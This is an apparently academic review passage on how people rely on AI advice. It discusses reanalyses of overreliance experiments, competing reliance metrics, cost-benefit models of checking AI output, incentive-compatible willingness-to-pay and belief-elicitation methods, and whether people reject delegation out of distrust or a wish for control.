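Guo and colleagues applied these definitions to data from three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Lai and Tan concluded that people decided better, and accepted the AI's predictions more often, when it gave them more information. Guo and colleagues found that always following the AI would have beaten the participants in almost every condition, and that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own answers. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to studying how people and AI can improve on each other. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap explaining its prediction. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but those who saw the accuracy were better at telling when to follow the AI.

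Bansal and colleagues (2021) used an AI that was about as accurate as people on multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't help further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made participants overrely. According to the reanalysis, participants in every condition followed the AI too often, but this lowered their scores very little. Almost all of the points they lost came from following it on the wrong questions. Trying to lower people's trust in general would therefore have addressed the smaller problem.

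In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others gave their own answer first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought how often participants followed the AI closer to the right level, without helping them choose when to follow it.

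The discrimination losses in these results are probably too high. Few cases in such data are exactly alike, so nobody can observe how often the AI is right about a given kind of case. In their main calculations, Guo and colleagues treat the observed cases as if they were all the possible cases, which in effect tells the ideal decision-maker who turned out to be right. They describe the resulting benchmark as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they grouped similar cases, worked out the best choice for each group, and report that their conclusions held.

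### Competing measures of appropriate reliance

Most experiments still use simpler measures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and sorted them into three views of appropriate reliance, which they call the traditional view (ten experiments), the appropriateness view (ten) and the dominance view (two). The table shows how each view classifies the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer.

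| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
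| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Researchers who take the traditional view don't consider what people answered before seeing the AI's advice. They report how often people's final answers follow wrong advice or depart from right advice, usually along with overall accuracy. Someone who had already made the same mistake as the AI counts as overreliant, even if the advice had no effect on them.

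The appropriateness view covers only cases where one party was right at first and the other wrong, since initial agreement reveals nothing about reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes. This view has two measures, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces from a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

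relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

For the trainee, relative AI reliance is 48/65 = 0.74 and relative self-reliance is 13/35 = 0.37. In a yes-or-no task, these are the earlier rates subtracted from 100 percent (100 − 26 and 100 − 63), so they have the same weakness. To score a perfect 1 on both, she would have to know which of the AI's answers were wrong within each type of case, which she cannot.

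Under the dominance view, researchers ask whether the AI's influence left people better or worse off than they would have been without it. One measure is weight on advice, which they use to see whether the AI moved people toward a correct decision. The names in this view are confusing because dropping a wrong answer for the AI's right one is called "beneficial over-reliance", but the same behavior is called "correct AI reliance" in the appropriateness view.

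A study's conclusion can depend on which view of overreliance it uses. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared people who saw different explanations of an AI's advice. Relative AI reliance was higher with explanations that included examples than with those that only listed important features. But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation, and on the dominance measure there was too little evidence to say whether examples helped. Examples may have made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, which would look like an improvement if only relative AI reliance were reported.

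A single score that covers both right and wrong advice can hide overreliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke the recommendation down. But the paper warns that explanations did not measurably help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise such a score.

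Warnings can cause the opposite problem, underreliance. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify images alone and then again with advice from a simulated AI. They told some participants to use the advice but stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on it. They used signal detection theory to measure sensitivity, which is how well people can tell two categories apart, regardless of any general leaning toward one answer. A sensitivity of 0 is guessing, and 1 corresponds to about 69 percent correct for someone with no such leaning. Right advice improved sensitivity by about 1.5 under neutral instructions and 1.4 under sceptical ones, a small difference but probably a real one. Wrong advice reduced it by 0.68 and 0.64 respectively, too close to show that scepticism protected anyone.

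### When checking costs more than it saves

All these measures leave out the effort of thinking carefully. Even the trainee's easy comparison between long and short credit histories might take some effort. By separating the two types, she could get ten more right answers per hundred cases than by always following the AI, so the effort is worthwhile only if an average gain of a tenth of a right answer per case outweighs it.

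The same reasoning applies to Ines, who pastes the chatbot's contract summaries into her reports unchecked. Say that 2 percent of summaries contain a serious error, that each error costs $50, and that Ines would catch 80 percent of the errors if she checked. On average, a check then saves 0.02 × 0.80 × $50 = $0.80. If checking takes a dollar's worth of her time, she is right to skip it. She will accept every wrong summary she receives, which is complete overreliance by the usual definition, and she will still be better off than if she had checked them all. In general, a check is worth making when

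error rate × chance of catching an error × cost of an error > cost of the check

With the other figures unchanged, Ines should start checking if the error rate rises above 2.5 percent or if an error costs more than $62.50.

This suggests a better definition. People overrely on an AI when they rely on it more than would best serve their goals, given what they could have known and the time, effort and money that checking takes. They underrely when they rely on it less than that, for example by spending a dollar on a check worth 80 cents. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), where the decision-makers are AI models, skipping a paid test of a collaborator was the best choice in 32 of 74 scenarios. In 17 scenarios, neither available test would have reduced later costs, even if it were free, because no result would have changed the best decision.

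Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance as typically unintentional and the result of misplaced trust or expectations. That seems true of many cases, but experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) suggest that people also weigh effort against reward. Participants accepted less wrong advice when they could earn a larger bonus for doing the task properly, and more when the AI's explanations were harder to understand. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly "a strategic choice". If so, some of what they measured was not overreliance under the definition that takes effort into account.

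Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive when a rational person will accept advice without solving the problem:

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − effort cost / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

If a right answer earns $1, a wrong one loses $1 and solving the problem takes 20 cents' worth of effort, the last term is 0.20/2 = 0.10. Someone who would be right 80 percent of the time should then accept the advice of any AI that is right at least 70 percent of the time. When the AI's accuracy is between 70 and 80 percent, Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, because the AI is less accurate than the person. But by their own formula the person gains from accepting the advice, so only somebody else who wants more accurate answers has reason to object.

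They tested a remedy with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to thirty distorted photographs. Participants could accept the AI's label for each photograph or classify it themselves. One group earned a flat reward for each right answer. The others received a smaller reward plus a bonus for classifying a photograph correctly themselves. The bonus applied either to every photograph or only to those where the AI was less confident.

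| Payment | Accepted the AI's label | Accuracy | Photographs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat reward | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every photograph | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus where the AI was less confident | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The targeted bonus made people slightly more accurate but slower. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 for the flat reward. An employer who cares about accuracy would therefore prefer the targeted bonus, unless they need as many right answers as possible in five minutes. The low acceptance rates make people look more independent than they were, because many participants pressed the button to solve the photograph themselves and then entered the AI's answer anyway. They did this most often when every photograph carried a bonus.

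Because thinking takes time and effort, decisions can get worse after AI arrives without anybody making a mistake. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows mathematically that good advice can lead an optimal decision-maker to gather less information, and that the final decision can suffer as a result. Suppose a correct decision is worth $10 and a $1 investigation raises someone's accuracy from 50 to 95 percent. Without AI, they should investigate, for an expected gain of $8.50. With a free AI that is 90 percent accurate, they can expect $9.00 without investigating. If they also investigated, their accuracy might rise to 97 percent, but their expected gain would fall to $8.70. They should therefore just follow the AI, which leaves them 50 cents better off than before, although their accuracy falls from 95 to 90 percent. A fall in accuracy after an organisation adopts AI therefore does not prove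 that its staff overrely on it.

An unchanged error rate does not show overreliance either. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts for as long as checking is expected to save more time than it takes. In his example, finding an error that is present takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and dealing with one that slips through takes 600. Checking is then worth the time only if more than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. With an AI that is wrong 10 percent of the time, the worker should spend about 12 minutes on each draft, and with one that is wrong 1 percent of the time, less than a minute. In both cases about 0.85 percent of the finished drafts will contain an error, because the worker takes the whole benefit of the better AI as saved time. This result depends on Lijo's assumptions about how quickly people find errors, and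 under other assumptions the rate changes somewhat. But an employer who bought a more accurate AI and saw no improvement in the finished work could not conclude that the staff had become careless.

### Whose goals count

The calculation changes if someone else bears most of the loss from Ines's errors. If an error causes her $50 worth of trouble but costs her employer $500, a check is still worth only 80 cents to her but $8 to the company. She will reasonably skip the check, even though the company would reasonably want it done.

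*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict. A worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. Both the worker and the institution gain from success and lose from failure, but by different amounts, and the worker bears more of the effort. Access to AI never leaves the worker worse off, since they can still do the task by hand. It can leave the institution worse off, because workers who are bad at spotting the AI's errors may find it best for themselves to delegate and check very little. This can happen even when workers are unbiased and have no false beliefs about the AI.

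In the model, for a given amount of checking, a worker does best by delegating either every task or none, so a small difference in skill can lead two workers to behave very differently. Improving the AI can also make some workers less valuable to the institution if it leads them to delegate more than the institution would like. These results are about idealised workers, and nobody has shown how common such cases are in real offices.

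Anyone who claims that a person overrelies on AI therefore needs to say whose goals they are judging by. Ines relies on AI too much for her employer's goals but not for her own, and a client who loses money because of a missing clause may have a third view. The employer could bring Ines's goals closer to its own by paying for the time she spends on checks or by making errors matter more to her. Training her to be more suspicious of AI would do little, because in this example she already knows exactly how often it is wrong.

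### The objection that nobody knows enough

Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case. Real users rarely know this, so it may seem unfair to call them overreliant for falling short.

The benchmark is useful even if nobody can reach it, because it shows how much room for improvement an experiment contains. Whether a participant should have done better, though, depends on what they could have known. Fok and Weld ask of their own definition, "Upon what information is that expectation computed?" A person might know only how often the AI has been right. They might also recognise situations where it fails, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Or they might have learned that it rarely raises a false alarm, and so accept its positive results and check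 only the negative ones.

Whether a person is overrelying can depend on what information they had. If the trainee's files had not shown the length of each credit history, she could not have separated easy cases from hard ones, and her best strategy would have been to follow the AI every time. The benchmark would then be 65 and the appropriate reliance level 100 percent, so she would be underrelying at 70 percent. Because she could see the histories, 70 percent is overreliance. Researchers should therefore calculate the benchmark from the information participants actually had. They can also recalculate it with more information to measure how much that information could improve decisions. Here, the credit histories allow someone who uses them well to get ten more cases right per hundred. A person may still fall short of the benchmark because they hold false beliefs about the AI, which is a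 different fault from using its advice badly.

The error rate is the hardest thing for a user to know, and learning it requires the checks they would like to skip. In Lijo's example, a worker would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.85 percent. Ines would probably need to check more than two thousand summaries, because her true error rate of 2 percent is so close to 2.5 percent, and she would need to be sure whether it was above or below that figure to know if checking saves more than it costs. But because the two rates are so close, a wrong guess would lose her little money. A check that costs $1 and saves 80 cents wastes only 20 cents. Users need good information about an AI's accuracy most when errors are expensive, and an employer with many people using the same tool can collect it far more cheaply than any one of them can.

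## How can payments reveal the value people place on AI help?

Researchers can measure how much people value AI help by their willingness to pay, the highest price at which they would buy access to it. Since people may gain by naming a false price, economists use incentive-compatible payment rules, which reward truthful answers. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism and the price list measure how much someone values the help, while a scoring rule measures their beliefs about it, such as how often they expect the AI to be right.

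### Bidding against a random price

In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) mechanism, published in 1964, a person states the highest price they would pay. A computer then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated one, the person buys at the drawn price. If it is higher, they don't buy.

Suppose access to an AI is worth 60 cents to Ines. The table shows her gain or loss at four possible prices if she bids 40, 60 or 80 cents.

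| Random price | Bids 40 cents | Bids 60 cents | Bids 80 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | Gains 30 | Gains 30 | Gains 30 |
| 50 cents | Doesn't buy | Gains 10 | Gains 10 |
| 70 cents | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Loses 10 |
| 90 cents | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |

If the help is worth 60 cents to her, a bid of 60 cents does at least as well as any other, whatever price the computer draws. Her bid determines whether she buys but not what she pays, so she can't lower the price by bidding low. If she bids 40 cents, she may miss the chance to buy the help for 50, and if she bids 80, she may have to pay 70 for it. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where the winner pays their own bid, she would do better to bid less than 60.

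### A trial at Clemson University

*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) describes a trial that uses this mechanism to put a price on AI help. The researchers registered the trial in August 2026 and had posted no results by late October.

In the planned study, 400 people count objects in images like those in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Each participant completes three rounds of 30 tasks, with a time limit. In one of the first two rounds, they can look at an AI's recommendation for each task, and in the other they work alone. Before the third round, they state the most they would pay to have the AI again, and a computer draws a price between $0.05 and $1.05. The AI is right two-thirds of the time. A right answer earns $0.25, and a wrong one costs $0.125, $0.25 or $0.375, depending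 on the participant's randomly assigned group.

Take a participant who is right 60 percent of the time on her own and attempts all 30 tasks. Alone, she makes 12 mistakes on average. If she always follows the AI, she makes 10. Each mistake she avoids earns her the reward and saves her the penalty, so

value of always following the AI = number of tasks × (AI's accuracy − own accuracy) × (reward + penalty)

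| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gain from each avoided mistake | Value over 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $0.125 | $0.375 | $0.75 |
| $0.25 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| $0.375 | $0.625 | $1.25 |

The mechanism cannot measure the last of these values. The highest possible price is $1.05, so anyone who bids at least that much always gets the AI and has no reason to choose one such bid over another. At the highest penalty, this problem affects anyone who is right less than about 61 percent of the time alone. People who are right more than two-thirds of the time alone gain nothing by always following the AI. At the highest penalty, bids can therefore measure the value of always following the AI only for people whose own accuracy is between about 61 and 66 percent. At the lowest penalty, the range is about 57 to 66 percent.

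The ceiling matters because one of the trial's main hypotheses is that willingness to pay rises with the penalty. For the participant in the table, the AI's value rises by 25 cents from the middle penalty to the highest, but only the first five cents of that rise fall within the range of prices.

The time limit complicates the same hypothesis because people may attempt more tasks when they have the AI, as Chupak and colleagues expect. Suppose the participant attempts only 24 tasks alone, still with 60 percent accuracy, but completes all 30 by following the AI. If skipped tasks neither earn nor cost anything, the AI is worth $1.35 to her at the lowest penalty, $1.30 at the middle one and $1.25 at the highest. Its value falls as the penalty rises because she makes 10 mistakes with the AI and 9.6 without it. Participants could therefore be bidding rationally even if their bids do not rise with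 the penalty.

### Choosing from a price list

A price list breaks the valuation into a series of simple choices. In each row, the person chooses between making a decision themselves and handing it to an AI for a bonus that varies by row. The bonus can be negative, meaning the person pays to use the AI. At the end, the researcher picks one row at random and carries out the person's choice. Since any row might count, the person does best by treating each one as if it were the only one.

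Imagine a participant who expects to earn $5 from her own forecasts and $6 from an algorithm's.

| Bonus for handing over | Expected pay if she decides | Expected pay if she hands over |
|---|---|---|
| −$1.50 | $5.00 | $4.50 |
| −$0.50 | $5.00 | $5.50 |
| +$0.50 | $5.00 | $6.50 |
| +$1.50 | $5.00 | $7.50 |

If she cares only about money, she will keep the decision in the first row and hand it over in the other three. If she hands it over only in the last two, she is turning down an expected 50 cents in the second row. The lowest bonus she would accept for handing it over is then between −$0.50 and +$0.50, whereas on expected earnings alone she should accept anything above −$1. The difference, between $0.50 and $1.50, measures her reluctance to use the algorithm. Researchers call such reluctance algorithm aversion.

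Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, used a list of this kind in an experiment where they could measure the algorithm's accuracy. They compared people's choices with and without information about its performance. The information made people more willing to rely on the algorithm when doing so cost more than relying on their own judgement. Even so, participants used the algorithm less than its performance justified.

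The list let Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf see at which prices the information mattered, whereas a single question about whether to use the algorithm would have covered only one price. It makes sense that the effect appeared where using the algorithm cost money, since a person needs a good reason to pay for an algorithm but may accept a bonus to use one without knowing much about it.

The remaining underuse is harder to interpret, because a price reflects both what people believe about an algorithm and how they feel about using it. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates the two in a mathematical model. An evaluator may think that algorithms are less able than people, or may dislike choosing an algorithm even when it is equally good. If the aversion disappears once people have precise information about quality, beliefs were the cause. In the experiment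 by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, information reduced the underuse but did not end it, so beliefs probably explain part of it. The rest could be dislike, doubts the information did not settle, or a control premium, which is money people give up to keep a decision in their own hands. The same two economists study this premium in *Delegating in the Age of AI* (2025).

Algorithm aversion is also not universal. Antoniou asked people online to judge whether answers to economic questions were correct, telling them that the answers came from either human economists or AI chatbots. Participants did not favour the human answers. The two experiments do not contradict each other, though, because judging an answer differs from handing over a decision that affects one's pay.

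A price list is less precise than a BDM bid because it gives a range instead of a single figure. But each choice is easier to understand, and the researcher can spot people who switch back and forth between rows, which suggests they are confused or not paying attention.

### Paying people for honest beliefs

To find out whether a low price reflects a low opinion of the AI, researchers also need to measure what people believe about its accuracy. A quadratic scoring rule pays people more the closer their stated belief is to what happens. Suppose a participant reports the probability *r* that the AI will be right on a task that the researcher picks at random. The outcome is 1 if the AI is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the participant receives, in dollars:

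pay = 1 − (*r* − outcome)²

If the participant truly believes that the AI will be right with probability *p*, their expected pay is

1 − *p*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *p*)*r*² = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when *r* equals *p* and lowers the expected pay otherwise, so participants earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks the AI is right 70 percent of the time expects to earn 79 cents by reporting 70 percent, 75 cents by reporting 50 percent, and 70 cents by reporting 100 percent.

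In the Clemson trial, participants report their beliefs about the AI's accuracy by spreading tokens across bins that stand for different accuracy levels, and a quadratic rule determines their pay. The spread of tokens distinguishes a participant who is confident that the AI is right about two-thirds of the time from one who thinks it could be right anywhere from a third of the time to always. Both might give the same figure if asked for a single estimate, but the second has much more to learn from watching the AI work.

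Chupak and colleagues also ask participants after each round how many tasks they think they got right, but don't pay them for accuracy. They combine these estimates with the rewards and penalties to calculate how much each participant thinks the AI adds to their earnings. The result is very sensitive to small errors. At the middle penalty, a participant who expects 20 right answers with the AI and 18 without it believes the AI adds $1.00. If she inflates her unaided score to 20 when she reports it, the AI's calculated value drops to zero, and her bid might look irrationally high when she only misreported her score.

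### Do people understand the rules?

A payment rule that rewards honesty in theory may not produce honest answers if people misunderstand it. Cason and Plott (2012), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, tested the BDM mechanism on a card that participants could exchange for two dollars. The mechanism should have produced a value of two dollars, but it did not. Cason and Plott concluded that some participants had misunderstood what kind of game they were playing, and that economists may mistake such errors for unusual preferences.

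The same mistake could make people seem averse to AI. A participant in the Clemson trial might value the AI at $1.00 but think she will have to pay her own bid, as in an ordinary auction. Given that false belief, her best bid would be about 53 cents, halfway between the lowest price and her true value. A researcher who treated the bid as her true value would conclude that she undervalued the AI by almost half.

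But misunderstanding does not explain every odd result. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) studied people's tendency to demand more for giving up something they own than they would pay to get it. It used a price-list version of the mechanism that let the researchers identify who understood it. The endowment effect remained strong among participants who had valued a known sum of money correctly and could calculate what their choices would earn them. If the effect also applies to AI tools, an employee who already has a chatbot will demand more to give it up than an otherwise identical colleague would pay to get it. A study of AI's value therefore needs to state whether its participants were buying access or giving it up.

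Researchers can reduce confusion by testing people before they bid. Fu and Hanaki (2025), in *Paying AI to Detect AI*, quizzed participants on the instructions, explained any wrong answer and repeated the question until the participant got it right. Researchers could also have people bid first for something with an obvious value, such as Cason and Plott's card. Anyone who bids far from two dollars for the card has probably misunderstood the rule, so their bids for an AI should be given little weight.

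### Risk and false reports

The calculation for the quadratic rule assumes that people want to earn as much as possible on average. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer to report a number closer to 50 percent, which reduces the difference between the good and the bad payment. Suppose their satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, so that each extra cent matters less than the one before. If they believe that the AI is right 70 percent of the time, they do best by reporting about 65 percent.

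*The Binarized Scoring Rule* offers a solution to this problem, in which the person wins one of two fixed prizes. They win the larger prize if their error, calculated with a formula set in advance, is smaller than a random number, and the smaller prize otherwise. A more accurate report raises the chance of winning the larger prize. Because there are only two possible payments, a cautious person and a gambler both do best by reporting what they believe.

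In practice, the rule led many people to misreport. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) found that participants gave more false reports when they had information about the incentives. When people chose directly among the incentives, most did not pick the one that should have been best for them. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reports that error rates exceeded 40 percent when the incentives were transparent, and that only 15 percent of participants consistently told the truth. False reports tended toward the centre of the scale, and a replication report on the 2022 paper confirmed that bias.

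Reports pulled toward 50 percent would distort estimates of how much people think an AI can help them. Suppose a participant believes that the AI is right 90 percent of the time and that she is right 60 percent of the time. If both reports move a quarter of the way toward 50, she will report 80 and 57.5. The difference shrinks from 30 points to 22.5, and a bid that matches her real beliefs will seem a third too high. The Clemson trial uses a quadratic rule instead of the binarized rule and pays only for beliefs about the AI, so its participants may not make the same errors. But its researchers should check whether the reports cluster near 50 percent.

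Danz and colleagues found that people were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives. Participants who are told that honesty pays best, and believe it, don't need to see the payment formula, and may try to outwit it if they do. Payment may not be necessary either. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises experiments in which Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several paid methods with a simple unpaid question. Online, the more complex methods did not always produce better data. Since much research on AI advice takes place online, a simple unpaid question may sometimes be good enough for measuring beliefs, which people have less reason to misstate than the price they would pay.

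Dislike of risk also complicates BDM bids. A cautious person still does best by bidding truthfully, but their bid is the value they place on the AI after allowing for risk. If they are unsure how accurate the AI is, they may bid less than someone who expects the same accuracy on average but doesn't mind uncertainty. A low bid can therefore come from general caution about money and have little to do with AI.

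### When a false answer costs almost nothing

Even people who understand a rule have little reason to be careful if a mistake costs them a fraction of a cent. In the Clemson trial, prices range over one dollar. If every price is equally likely, and the bid and the true value both lie within that range, a bid *d* dollars away from the true value costs the participant *d*²/2 dollars on average. A bid 20 cents off therefore costs two cents on average. The researchers pay participants for only one of the three rounds, selected at random, so the expected cost is about 0.7 cents. Someone earning money from online studies may reasonably decide that working out a more accurate bid isn't worth the time.

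A higher maximum price would remove the ceiling but make false bids cost participants even less. Prices would have to go above $3.12 to cover someone who is right only half the time and faces the highest penalty. If they ran from $0.05 to $3.25, the computer would be less likely to draw a price between the participant's bid and her true value, which is the only case in which a false bid loses her money. The same 20-cent error would then cost her about 0.2 cents. Multiplying all the payments by ten would help. Counting only the third round for everyone would also help, because it would triple the cost of a careless bid, and it would be much cheaper.

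Small stakes can lead to careless bids, but these do less damage when researchers compare groups. With roughly 133 people at each penalty level, the errors will mostly average out if bids are too high as often as they are too low. They will still weaken any correlation between individual bids and beliefs, just as noise weakens the correlation between trust and reliance. Averaging also won't remove errors that shift everyone's bids in the same direction, such as those from treating the mechanism as an ordinary auction.

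Some experiments use the BDM procedure without making the bids binding. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026), 117 people in the United States rated texts from four chatbots and then bid for access to the one they preferred, using an allocation of $15. The average bid was $6.70, and 12.8 percent of participants bid nothing. People who rated a chatbot's writing as more beautiful did not bid significantly more for it. Karim describes the bids as hypothetical or weakly incentivised because they did not affect payments or access.

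The argument for truthful bidding doesn't apply when bids have no real consequences. Participants can bid $15 without overpaying, or zero without missing out on anything. The average bid was not far below $7.50, the middle of the scale, where bids might well fall if many people had no clear idea of the value. The bids are stated preferences collected in an auction format, so they are much weaker evidence than bids that cost real money. Karim's finding may still be correct, since people may notice good prose without wanting to pay extra for it.

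### Why a high price does not prove overreliance

Willingness to pay measures how much people think AI help is worth to them, which can differ greatly from what it adds to their results. Schleef (2026) measured people's attitudes to risk and used them to rank options by how well they suited each person. On average, people were willing to pay for the algorithm that produced these rankings, but the amount hardly depended on how much each person stood to gain from it. Schleef concludes that willingness to pay reflects more than the algorithm's value to the consumer.

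Fu and Hanaki found that people will pay more for AI than for human help that is just as good. They asked 158 students in Japan to estimate what percentage of each of 22 news articles an AI had written, then to reread the article and estimate again. For the second reading, some students could bid for help from a detector based on ChatGPT, while others could bid to chat with another participant. Students bid more for the detector than others bid for the chat, although the detector did not improve estimates more than a human partner did.

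Final accuracy was about 76 percent in both groups for articles written partly or wholly by GPT-2, an old, weak language model. For those written by the much stronger GPT-4o, it was about 68 percent in the detector group and 70 percent in the other. A student who answered "50 percent" every time would have scored 72.5 percent. Neither kind of help made a measurable difference, with accuracy only 0.2 percentage points higher in rounds where students had it. Yet after seeing how they had done in the first half, students were more likely to raise their bids for the detector.

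Fu and Hanaki interpret this as overreliance on AI. The bids suggest that students overestimated the detector, but they do not show how closely those who bought it followed its advice. Some students may also have paid for the detector out of curiosity, or bid little for a partner because they felt awkward chatting with a stranger. A person can also pay too much for advice and still use it sensibly. For example, Paul might pay more than Ines for a chatbot subscription but still check every clause of its summaries.

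The same bid can also be too high for one person and too low for another. Suppose two participants in the Clemson trial face the middle penalty and both bid 60 cents. One is right 60 percent of the time alone, so always following the AI is worth $1.00 to her and she has bid too little. The other is right 65 percent of the time alone, so always following the AI is worth only 25 cents to him and he has bid too much. Researchers can tell these cases apart by comparing each bid with the participant's results in the round without AI.

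The trial will also record when participants reveal a recommendation and when they press a button to enter it as their answer. Participants who pay for the AI and look at its recommendations may still type in their own counts. The trial will not ask participants to answer before seeing the recommendation, so the researchers cannot calculate how often the AI changed someone's mind.

The random price also lets researchers compare what people would pay for the AI with how much it increases their earnings. Among participants who bid 60 cents, those who draw a price of 30 cents get the AI in the third round, and those who draw 90 cents don't. Because chance alone decides who gets it, the difference in the two groups' earnings, before subtracting the price, estimates how much the AI helps people who value it at 60 cents. If it adds only 20 cents, they overvalued it. To find out whether they also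 overrelied on it, the researchers would need to know which recommendations they accepted and whether they could have recognised the wrong ones with reasonable effort.

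## Does refusing to delegate show distrust or a wish for control?

People who refuse to hand a decision to an AI may expect it to do worse than they would, or they may want to decide for themselves even if that costs them money. The refusal alone does not show the reason. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by also letting people delegate to a human. In a recent comparison, people were even more reluctant to delegate to the human than to the AI. But a wish for control cannot explain one result from older experiments.

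### What a human agent adds

The participant in the price-list example expected an algorithm to earn her $1 more than her own forecasts, so on earnings alone she should pay up to $1 to delegate to it. Suppose she instead demands a 20-cent bonus to delegate. A researcher who had offered her only the algorithm might attribute all her reluctance to a dislike of algorithms. Now suppose the researcher also offers a human agent who would earn her as much as the algorithm, and she demands 60 cents to delegate to him.

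| | AI agent | Human agent |
|---|---|---|
| Most she should pay to hand over | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Bonus she demands | $0.20 | $0.60 |
| Total reluctance | $1.20 | $1.60 |

She gives up the same control in both cases, so control does not explain the 40-cent difference. She minds delegating to the AI less than to the human. The comparison works only if she knows how well both agents perform, because otherwise she may expect one to earn her more. Even then, it does not fully explain the $1.20, because she may want control but may also distrust the AI a little and the human a lot.

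In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf made this comparison in two paid laboratory experiments, one on hiring, which involves judging people, and one on forecasting. The experiments also differed in the kind and number of decisions. The researchers measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent, so a difference between the two cannot come from one group being more trusting than another. Participants delegated too little to both agents, even when they knew that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

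Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions. Their results are good evidence against a particular dislike of AI, since people were less willing to delegate to a human than to AI. They are weaker evidence that people want control, because overconfidence would also reduce delegation to both agents. A participant may accept that the agent usually does better but think she is an exception. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that people made too little use of AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy, not because they underestimated the AI's.

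### Putting a price on control

A control premium is the money a person gives up to keep a decision. To measure it, researchers have to rule out beliefs about who would decide better as the reason for keeping the decision. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a way to do this with human agents. They distinguished a decision right's instrumental value, the better outcome it brings, from its intrinsic value, what holding it is worth for its own sake.

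In the first part of their experiment, a participant could make a decision about a project herself or leave it to another participant, the agent. The project's chance of success depended on the effort of whoever made the decision. The participant stated the least effort she would accept from the agent, and kept the decision if the agent offered less. At that minimum, she should be indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over. In the second part, the researchers turned both options into lotteries with the same chances and payoffs but no decision attached, and measured what each lottery was worth to her.

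Suppose Ines would have a 60 percent chance of winning $10 if she decided herself, and she will hand over the decision only to an agent who offers at least a 70 percent chance. Later, with no decision to keep or hand over, she values a 60 percent chance of $10 at $5.50 and a 70 percent chance at $6.50. She had treated deciding herself at 60 percent as equal to delegating at 70 percent, so keeping the decision must have been worth $1 to her. Her dislike of risk lowers both valuations but doesn't explain why she treated unequal chances as equal. Distrust doesn't explain it either, because the agent has already committed to the effort needed for the 70 percent chance.

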